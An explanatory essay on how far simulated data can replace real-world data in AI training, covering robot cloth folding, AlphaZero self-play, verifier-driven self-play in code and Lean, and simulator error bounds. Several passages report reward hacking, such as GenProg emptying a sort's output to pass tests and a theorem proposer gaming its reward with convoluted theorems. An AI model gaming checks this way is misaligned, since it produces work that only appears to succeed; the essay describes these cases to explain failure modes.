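# Real-world data and simulated data in AI training: what simulation can and cannot replace

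## The claim, and what counts as real and simulated data

Developers get training data for AI systems in two ways. They can collect real-world data by gathering what people have written and filmed or by logging what a machine does at work. They can also generate simulated data by running a program that computes what would happen if, for example, a robot moved its arm or a player moved a piece. Many systems now learn from both, and researchers disagree about how far simulated data can replace real-world data.

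Experiments with clothes-folding robots give mixed evidence on whether simulated data can replace real-world data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *FoldNet++*, taught robots to flatten and fold a crumpled T-shirt using 120,000 practice episodes, all from a simulator, which is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. On real tables, with shirts the robots had never handled, the best of the resulting models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry in a garment-folding contest whose first round took place in simulation. The entry came first of 62 teams, with 79.63% of folds successful, but the system could not fold clothes on a real robot until Larchenko retrained it on a mixture that included about 1,300 episodes with real cloth.

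The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues randomly varied the cameras, the robots' positions and the cloth's physical properties during training, so that a real shirt on a real table would look like one more variation. Larchenko's system had become sensitive to fine details of the simulator's images. Shrinking each camera image in two steps instead of one, which a person would hardly notice, markedly lowered its score even in simulation. Larchenko also had three months for the simulated round but little more than a week for the real one. For most of those three months, Larchenko assumed the garments were adult clothes, and learned that they were children's sizes only when assembling the real robot.

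The claim, which generalises from cases like Larchenko's, is that a system trained on data at the scale of a whole civilisation would outperform one trained on simulated data. Civilisational-scale data means the accumulated record of human activity together with the experience of AI systems at work across the economy. The claim is hard to assess in this broad form because "simulated" covers several different things, and "outperform" is used without specifying what the two systems being compared have in common.

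### Learning by acting and learning by copying

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by acting and receiving a score. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, which for a folding robot is the exact shape of the shirt and the position of the arms. The robot observes only part of that state, in Larchenko's case through three camera images and the angles of twelve joints. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps these observations to an *action*, here a plan for the next second of joint movement. The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. A *reward* is a number that measures how well the attempt is going, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence from the first observation to the end of the attempt. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over the T steps of an attempt.

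Someone has to choose the reward, and choosing it well takes skill. The contest counted a fold as a success when the distances between marked points on the garment met set limits. A score that arrives only at the end gives a learner almost no information about its early movements. For most garment types, Larchenko therefore gave half a point for reaching an intermediate fold and the other half for finishing. A failed attempt lost any points it had earned, so a half-folded shirt could not score higher than an untouched one.

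On a real robot, physics supplies the next state. In a simulator a program has to compute it, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, splits the computation into two parts:

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)  and  oₜ ~ O(· | sₜ)

The first expression gives the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and depends on masses, friction and the simulator's time step. The second gives the probabilities of the sensor readings, and depends on cameras, lighting and noise. Either can differ from reality, as can the starting conditions for training and the success criterion. Any of these differences can contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the loss in performance when a policy is moved from the simulator to the real world.

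Imitation needs no reward. The learner receives records of someone doing the task and learns to predict what the demonstrator did next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of human text. Its weakness is that the records cover the states a competent demonstrator reached, and the learner leaves those states after its first mistake. *Physical AI* gives the standard result. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step in the states the demonstrator visits, its performance over T steps can fall short of the demonstrator's by an amount that grows as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the shortfall. When an expert instead labels the states the learner reaches, the bound on the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert can recover from a wrong move with limited loss of performance. Collecting such labels requires the learner to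 act, either in the world or in a simulator.

Robots can learn by imitation or by reinforcement learning with either real or simulated data. Chen and colleagues used imitation in simulation. A rule-based program produced the demonstrations, using the exact position of every collar and hem, and the robots copied them. Larchenko used reinforcement learning in simulation, while other groups run it directly on real robots, with a person ready to take over.

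### The kinds of data

Real data comes partly from the human record, meaning the books, code, video and paperwork that people have produced. The record is vast, but much of it leaves out what a learner would need in order to act. A video of someone opening a drawer shows the drawer moving but not the force on the handle. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay on the limits of automated AI research, similarly argues that for most jobs the record contains writing about the task but not the steps taken to do it. Code is the main exception, since the text of a program is the work itself.

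Deployment data is what a system gathers while doing real work for real users. It includes the system's own mistakes and their consequences, which records of competent people mostly lack. It is also repetitive, because ordinary operation is mostly routine. Demonstrations that people stage to train a robot don't fit neatly into either deployment data or the human record. For the dataset DROID, 50 people at 13 institutions steered robot arms and gathered 76,000 trajectories in a year. These demonstrations are closer to the human record, because a person chose the movements, but they have the advantage of recording the robot's own body.

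Simulated data comes from several kinds of program, including hand-written simulators and world models. In a hand-written simulator, people write the rules, such as those of chess or the equations for a falling shirt. A world model is a simulator made of a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what follows an action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, turns a written prompt into an environment that a user can move through, and keeps it consistent for several minutes. Engineers can usually trace an error in a hand-written simulator to a wrong number or a missing mechanism, but in a world model they can only search the network's weights.

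Language models, which can write both text and tasks, are the remaining source. A model can make up thousands of mathematics problems and attempt them, and a verifier, a program that reliably checks answers, keeps the correct attempts. Developers also build reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are scored tasks that a language-model agent learns from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to videogames for AI models. In one environment, the agent might have to rebuild an existing piece of software, with tests to score the result. Usage varies between fields. *Physical AI* uses "simulated" only for the output of physics engines and calls the output of learned models "generated", but here simulated data covers all three sorts.

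### Where the border blurs

Most simulators contain real measurements. Engineers record how a real arm or garment moves, then search for the masses, stiffness and friction that make the simulated one move the same way. Much of Timothy B. Lee's argument in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* rests on this dependence on real data. Roboticists call a transfer "zero-shot" when the policy has had no further training on the real robot. *Physical AI* points out that real data may still have shaped the simulator's settings, the scenes, the vision system or the choice of which version of the policy to test.

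For example, the main shirt-folding model that Chen and colleagues trained on simulated data started from π0, a robot-control network already trained largely on real robot data. To check how much this mattered, they also trained a version whose action-producing part started from scratch. It still did well, although its vision and language parts kept their earlier training. *FabricBench* (2026), a set of cloth-handling tests for two-armed robots, reports a starker comparison using π0's successor, π0.5. The network failed every real trial on all six tasks until it was trained on simulated cloth, after which it succeeded in some. *FabricBench* credits this success entirely to the simulated demonstrations, which seems to go too far. The comparison shows that the earlier training was not enough by itself, but not whether the simulated demonstrations would have been enough without it.

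Real data can also fail to match the conditions in which a model will be used. Larchenko never had access to the robot used in the final test, and collected practice data at home with different cameras and lighting. Larchenko gave these recordings less weight in training than the organisers' recordings, which were closer to the test conditions.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weak claim is that real data is more useful per sample than simulated data. This is plausible, but only when comparing data of the same kind, such as one robot trajectory with another. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks five sources of robot training data, based on a trade-off between how easily each can be scaled up and how directly it applies to a robot. Recordings from real robots rank highest, followed by data from handheld grippers, video of people, simulation, and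 general images and text from the web. Simulation ranks above web data, even though web data is real, because a simulated trajectory contains commands that a robot can execute and a photograph does not.

Even real samples that closely match the task may not improve results. When Chen and colleagues added 1,000 human-steered demonstrations with real shirts, success fell from nine attempts in ten to six in ten. They attribute the drop to a conflict between how the human operators moved and how the rule-based program moved. When they used only the moments just before each grasp, success returned to nine in ten and the average attempt shortened from 626 steps to 458. Ten attempts per condition are too few to establish that the real data did harm, but the results don't support the idea that real samples help regardless of how they are used.

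The middle claim is that some skills cannot be learned from any amount of simulation. This does not follow from the weak claim, because samples that are each worth very little can still add up if each one teaches something new. The middle claim requires a ceiling, a level of skill that real practice passes but simulated practice never does. It also requires a restriction on which simulators count, because practice in a perfect copy of the world would by definition be as good as practice in the world. The claim must therefore be that nobody could build a good enough simulator without first gathering the real data in question. Ceilings are easy to find for a particular simulator. If its equations omit the way a cable twists, neither adjusting its settings nor running it for longer will add the twisting.

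*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers can lack quantity (more data like what they have), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills), or coverage (data on knowledge and skills that are missing altogether). Simulators are good at supplying quantity, and with a reliable verifier they can also supply quality. The middle claim is mainly about coverage.

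The strong claim is that advanced capability therefore cannot be built up inside a data centre. This inference relies on two unstated premises. The first is that the skills simulation cannot teach matter to advanced capability. The second is that a system that leaves the data centre without those skills cannot learn them quickly from a modest amount of real experience. Someone could accept that no simulator will ever teach negotiation and still reject the strong claim, because they expect a sufficiently fast learner to master it after a few weeks of real negotiation.

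### Equal samples, equal cost or equal time

Suppose a laundry wants a robot that folds shirts. An operator can steer the real robot through 100 folds a day at $10 a fold. A simulator takes 30 days and $50,000 to build, and then produces 100,000 folds a day at five cents each. Suppose also that the weak claim is true, and the robot learns as much from one real fold as from twenty simulated ones. The table therefore counts twenty simulated folds as one real fold.

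| Terms of the comparison | Real practice | Simulated practice | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 folds each | 10,000 | 500 | Real |
| $100,000 each | 10,000 | 50,000 | Simulated |
| 10 days each | 1,000 | 0 | Real |
| 60 days each | 6,000 | 150,000 | Simulated |

The result changes if the simulator leaves out how damp cotton clings, so that no number of simulated folds can teach more than 4,000 real ones would. Real practice then wins both at $100,000 and at 60 days. The simulator still leads from day 31, just after it starts running, until day 40, when the operator completes the 4,000th real fold. A laundry that had to open between those days would do better with the simulator.

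The invented speeds are modest. *Physical AI* reports that the developers of GR00T N1, a control model for humanoid robots, produced 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours. At that rate, they produced as many trajectories in a little over an hour as the DROID collectors gathered in a year. The rate leaves out the labour of building the scenes, which can be a large part of the cost.

A researcher who wants to know what a dataset contains will compare real and simulated data at equal numbers of samples, and a firm with a budget will compare them at equal cost. The dispute over the strong claim is largely about elapsed time. Transformer interviewed people on both sides and found that they disagreed much more about timing than about the eventual outcome. Reed defends the claim, arguing that the data needed for most work will come into existence only as AI systems spread through the economy.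 Lee and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are sceptical for related reasons. Forethought, a research organisation, disputes the claim, arguing that AI researchers inside a data centre could devise a learning method that needs little real data, so shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

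## Learning inside an exact simulation: games, mathematics and code

The case for simulated data is strongest where the simulator is exact. The rules of chess fit in a short program, and the positions it computes are the same ones two people would reach over a board. The starting position and winning condition are also the same, so there is no sim-to-real gap. Even Lee, who argues in Understanding AI that most real problems are unlike chess, accepts that a computer that wins at chess has won the real game.

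### Self-play in Go and chess

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended this self-play method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero.

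AlphaZero contains one neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Its weights, θ, start at random values, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. *Search.* From the current position, the program explores a tree of possible continuations. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network considers probable, or that led to positions with a high estimated value. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, **π**.
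2. *Play.* The program chooses a move using **π**, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. *Train.* The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small.
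4. *Repeat.* The updated network guides the next games.

The loop works because the search, which looks several moves ahead, usually plays better than the network does alone. Once the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and plays better still. The results of finished games stop the value estimates from drifting away from what actually wins. Both the search and the scoring depend on the simulator, which has to give the right next position even for moves that no human has played.

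AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play alone, beat versions trained on human games. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2017 that after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this match does not isolate the effect of the human games. DeepMind therefore also trained a network of the new design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

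AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training and, when fully trained, beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours, then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. In shogi, it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours and won their match with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses. Stockfish judged positions using features designed by human experts, so the chess match compares self-play with a different kind of human knowledge. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings.

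These short training times required an enormous amount of practice. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks, so AlphaZero used about 20,000 chip-hours of play in the four hours it took to pass Stockfish. Over the full run, the network trained on nearly 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. AlphaZero needed far more examples than a human player does, but they were easy to generate and exactly correct.

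### Where the information comes from

AlphaZero's success seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some unknown fact about the world, S a source of data about it, and f any procedure that someone applies to the source, such as running a simulator or training a network. Then

I(W; f(S)) ≤ I(W; S)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about the world but cannot add any. The procedure may use random numbers, provided that they are unrelated to W.

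Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and that an engineer who has never tossed it writes a simulator that assumes 0.5. After a billion simulated tosses, the share of heads will be within a few hundred-thousandths of 0.5. Running the simulator for longer makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because its output does not depend on the real coin. By contrast, 400 real tosses will give about 240 heads. For a fair coin, the standard error of the share of heads would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, so a share of 0.6 is four standard errors from 0.5. A fair coin would give at least 240 heads less than once in 20,000 sets of 400 tosses.

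The engineer could improve the simulator by tossing the real coin. If 100 tosses gave 57 heads, the engineer might set the simulated probability of heads to 0.57. The simulated tosses would then contain some information about the coin, but never more than the 100 real tosses did. In a billion simulated tosses, the share of heads would be very close to 0.57.

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero needed no other information about which moves are best. But nobody can search the whole game to find those moves. Training supplied the computation needed to turn some of what the rules imply into something a player can use.

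Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the conflict appears only because classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For a learner with limited computation, they define a different measure. Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

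The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner can extract within time T, and the second measures what still looks random to that learner. Both depend on T, so computation can increase the structure available to a limited learner even when it creates no information in the classical sense.

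Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They gave language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computation and learned much more structure. The three rules are almost identical as programs and take the same amount of computation to run, so the size of a simulator and the amount of data it produces don't show how much a model can learn from it.

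The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, some with the moves before the final position and others with the final position first. The second order is harder to predict, because predicting the moves requires working out how the game could have reached that position. It also had higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were later better at judging which side was ahead.

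Simulated coin tosses contain no information about the real coin, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good random-number program has almost no epiplexity. A simulator that is rich in structure but wrong about the world is a harder case for a developer. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can extract, but Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. A detailed simulation of the wrong physics could therefore score highly on epiplexity.

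### Practice with a verifier

In mathematics and code, as in chess, a program can decide whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and running a Python program shows what it outputs. But mathematics and code lack chess's built-in supply of suitable problems. A chess program that trains by playing itself always starts from the same position and faces an opponent as strong as it is. In mathematics, someone has to keep inventing problems that are neither trivial nor impossible.

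*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave this job to the model itself. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails or if the outputs differ. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The solver receives a reward for correct answers. If its average success rate on a task is r, the proposer receives 1 − r, or nothing when r is exactly 0 or 1. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver only occasionally gets right. The process began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

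The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard mathematics and coding tests, 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems people had collected. Its mathematics score improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although every practice task was about programs.

"Zero" in the title refers only to the practice tasks. Zhao and colleagues began with models that had already learned from a vast amount of text and code, whereas AlphaZero began with random weights. Gains depended on the starting model. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively, and the smallest appeared to stop improving on the practised kinds of task after about 200 training steps. Size cannot be the only reason, since Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports a similar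 pattern in models that taught themselves to use software tools: smaller models levelled off early, while a larger one was still improving after five rounds. In these experiments, self-play built on what models had learned from human data but did not replace it.

The verifier in this loop filters the tasks and scores the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two roles separately by having a model predict the output of Python programs, a task on which it initially scored 0.14. With the filter on, accuracy reached between 0.67 and 0.71, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its 16 attempts and not for matching the true output. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward tested.

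The failures had two causes. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. When it was rewarded for matching the true output, the practice set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the solver had nothing reliable to learn. Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every program has one definite output. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for true answers no longer collapsed, though they improved little if at all, and those rewarded for agreement still got worse. This suggests that an exact environment can partly replace the filter, as the rules do in chess.

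Self-play can stop providing useful practice even when a verifier checks answers reliably. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play on Lean theorems for much longer than earlier experiments had. The part of the system that invents theorems learned to earn its reward with needlessly convoluted ones, and eventually more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Lean could still check the proofs, but proving such theorems did not help the system solve the target problems. The researchers added a third role, a guide that scores each invented theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved problem. They estimate that this raised the share of problems the system would eventually solve by 7% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

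After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had practised on those same problems, making eight attempts per problem in each round, or about 1,600 attempts at each. The result shows that a small model can keep learning from a verifier over many rounds, but not that it became better at mathematics than the larger one.

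Whether such a process could continue indefinitely depends partly on how mathematics is structured. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) model theorems as points in a network, with related theorems linked. They show that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and the program that proposes new theorems moves through it in a suitable random way. Their proof relies on assumptions about what a trained prover can do, and they also had to deal with the tendency to generate artificially complex theorems.

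Another remedy is to reintroduce human-written text. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads passages from 20,000 documents and writes questions whose answers are in the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. This extends self-play to subjects in which no program can check an answer, because the document supplies the correct one. The table gives average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests, including scores for R-Zero, another self-play method, in which the model writes its own questions and has no outside check on the answers.

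| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with all four models, but the documents may not explain its whole lead. Without the documents, the smaller Qwen model scored 40.7 instead of 43.9. With the documents but Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer, it also scored 40.7, compared with 44.9 under SPICE's own reward. How the system scored its questions therefore mattered about as much as where the questions came from. The documents may matter more in longer runs. Liu and colleagues note that R-Zero gets worse after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of the answers it trains on drops from 79% to 63%.

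The goal used in self-play can also limit how much a model improves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes SPIN, a method in which a language model trains against its own previous version. In theory, the model converges on the distribution of the data it began with. If that data consists of human answers, a perfectly trained model will answer as people do. AlphaZero had no such limit because its goal was to win rather than to imitate. Higher accuracy can also hide other losses. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which models became more accurate on their first attempt, but their answers grew less varied and they performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

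### Mathematics in late 2026

OpenAI said that its existing mathematics benchmarks no longer distinguished between models, so it turned to open research problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). In September 2026, the company announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*).

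On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed the major claims and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

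About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

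Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. Translating problems into Lean can introduce errors. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems that software had translated from ordinary mathematics, and kept 3,323 after another model screened out those it judged unprovable because of translation errors. Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or worth having. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved, but could not make sense of the paper.

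The manuscripts are also weak evidence about simulated data. They show how far a model can get in a field where programs can check much of the work, but not how much of its ability came from checked practice and how much from mathematics that people had already written.

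## How errors in a simulator become errors in the learned behaviour

A simulator can reproduce the positions in a chess game exactly, but it can only approximate what a real shirt, box or leg will do. Suppose a simulator gives cardboard too much friction, so that a simulated robot can lift a box with a light squeeze. If a light grip is also quicker, it earns a higher reward than a firm one, and after many attempts the policy always squeezes lightly. The real box then slips, and the policy has never practised recovering one, because the same friction error kept the simulated boxes from slipping.

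Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the world the *reality gap*. *Noise and the reality gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995), which used the term early on, tested whether robot controllers developed in simulation would work on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the sim-to-real gap, which is the resulting difference in a policy's performance. A policy that tolerates the differences can work well on a real robot even if it was trained in a crude simulator, but a careful simulator can still produce a policy that fails if the simulator's only mistake comes at a critical moment.

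### Sources of error

Errors in a simulator's *dynamics* give the wrong next state, and physical contact is a common source of these errors. In the experiments with a two-armed robot in *PGDG* (2026), the simulator treated a cardboard object as rigid. Real cardboard compresses under pressure and its edges round off, which lowers the effective friction and changes the direction in which the surfaces push on each other. In 40 real trials of each of four tasks, unexpected slipping was the main cause of failure in all four. *PGDG* attributes the slipping mainly to these differences between the simulated and real cardboard.

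Ignoring delay is another error in the dynamics. Most simulators have motors produce the requested torque at once, but a real motor lags behind its command, and gears and electronics add to the lag. If an arm moves at one metre per second and responds 50 milliseconds late, it is five centimetres away from where the simulator puts it.

A simulator can also compute the right state but produce the wrong *observation* of it. Many fast simulators draw images as an ideal pinhole camera would record them, without lens flare or the skew that appears when a real camera records a moving object row by row. Sensor noise is also hard to copy. Simulators usually add separate noise to each sensor, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that the readings of some groups of sensors rise and fall together, and that controllers transferred better when the simulator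 included this correlation. This matters because a policy can learn to average out independent errors. Averaging eight sensors reduces independent noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, but does not reduce noise that all eight share.

Even if every simulated episode is accurate, the episodes may have the wrong *distribution*, leaving out objects or situations that the real robot encounters. Larchenko made this mistake by assuming that the contest garments were adult sizes. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell missing situations from wrong physics. The robot uses a learned model to predict the outcome of each action, such as whether an object will end up inside a box. When a prediction fails, the robot recreates the scene in a simulator and repeats the action. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the simulator was adequate and the model had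 not learned about such scenes. If the outcomes differ, the failure comes from a mismatch between the simulator and the real world. The method assumes that the robot is not broken and that nobody has disturbed the scene.

The remaining source of error is the *objective*, which can reward behaviour in simulation that would not count as success in reality. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, has many examples from artificial evolution, a method that keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them at random and repeats. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

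This kind of error can occur even when the computation is exact. When researchers used the program-repair system GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

Errors in dynamics and observation can come from a wrong parameter or a missing mechanism. If the simulated coefficient of friction is 0.6 and the real one is 0.4, a better measurement will fix the error. But when several joints of a real robot accelerate at once, the battery's voltage drops and the motors lose torque, by an amount that depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. If the simulator has no model of the battery, no choice of friction or mass will reproduce this effect.

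Engineers often infer a simulator's parameters from recorded movements, which can make it hard to tell whether a parameter is wrong or a mechanism is missing. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table. Either high mass or high friction can explain the block's resistance, so a simulator may reproduce the recorded pushes with wrong values for both. Its predictions will then be wrong when the robot lifts the block, because lifting depends on the mass and not on the table's friction. A wrong parameter can also hide a missing mechanism. Reducing the friction of rigid simulated cardboard would reproduce some of the slipping seen with the real object, but it would not round off the edges. Engineers can check for this by fitting the parameters to some movements and testing them on others. If no values fit both, a mechanism is probably missing.

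### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* limits how much a given error in the simulator can make a fixed policy's value there differ from its value in the world. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. A policy's *value* is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward received t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a little below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and R, the value cannot exceed R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

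Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's reward is within εᵣ of the real one. Suppose also that its next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most εₚ in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. The policy's real and simulated values then differ by at most

εᵣ/(1 − γ) + γ εₚ R / (2(1 − γ)²)

The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Let D be the largest difference between the real and simulated values of any state. Three things contribute to it:

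1. The immediate rewards differ by at most εᵣ.
2. The simulator gives the wrong chance of reaching each next state. The real values of those states lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so none is more than R/(2(1 − γ)) from the midpoint. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, only these distances from the midpoint matter, and the contribution is at most γ εₚ R/(2(1 − γ)).
3. The simulator also gives the next states the wrong values. Those errors are at most D each, and discounting reduces their contribution to at most γD.

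Together these give D ≤ εᵣ + γ εₚ R/(2(1 − γ)) + γD. Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

If R = 1, γ = 0.99 and the rewards are exact, then εᵣ = 0 and values run from 0 to 100. The bound is 4.95 when εₚ = 0.001 and 99 when εₚ = 0.02. A bound of 99 guarantees almost nothing, even though the simulator misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step. 1/(1 − γ), here 100, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, the harm from errors in the dynamics can grow with the square of that number. The harm from reward errors grows only in proportion to it.

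Lobel and Parr show that the standard proof overestimates the error because it adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 100%. Their exact worst-case formula gives 4.72 and 49.7 for the same two cases. An example of the second case could be a walking robot that earns one point for every step it stays upright and nothing after a fall. If it never falls in the simulator, its simulated value is 100. If the real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, its real value is about 50.

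The loss can be up to twice as large when a developer uses the simulator to choose a policy, because the simulator may undervalue the policy that performs best in the real world and overvalue the one the developer picks.

In practice the damage is often much smaller, because the lemma covers the worst case, in which the simulator is as wrong as possible in every state and always in the harmful direction. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the actual difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors over the states that the policy visits. An error in simulating ice therefore has no effect if the robot never walks on ice, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

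L1 distance can also exaggerate physical error. If a real arm always stops at 30.0 centimetres and the simulated arm at 30.1, they end in different states, so the L1 distance is 2, the maximum possible, even though the millimetre may not matter. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) contains a version of the lemma for deterministic systems that uses the distance between states instead. It requires γL < 1, where L is an upper limit on how much one step, including the policy's reaction, can magnify a small difference. With γ = 0.99, L must be below about 1.01. Contact can easily break this condition, since a millimetre may decide whether a box stays on a table or falls off.

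Policies can also correct errors as they act. In the cardboard experiments, policies trained on physically simulated variations of the task did better on all four real tasks than policies trained on data that varied only in position. The researchers attribute the difference to learned recovery movements. A simulator also doesn't need to be equally accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to be accurate around high-scoring behaviour produced better control than one trained to be equally accurate in all states.

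### Why training makes errors worse

Training favours the policies that score highest in the simulator, and some score high because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1,000 policies would each score 50 points in the real world, and the simulator's scores for them have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score will be about 66. A policy with a real score of 60 would usually score lower than that in the simulator, so the developer would discard it. With a million policies that really score 50, the highest simulated score would be about 74, but the chosen policy would be no better.

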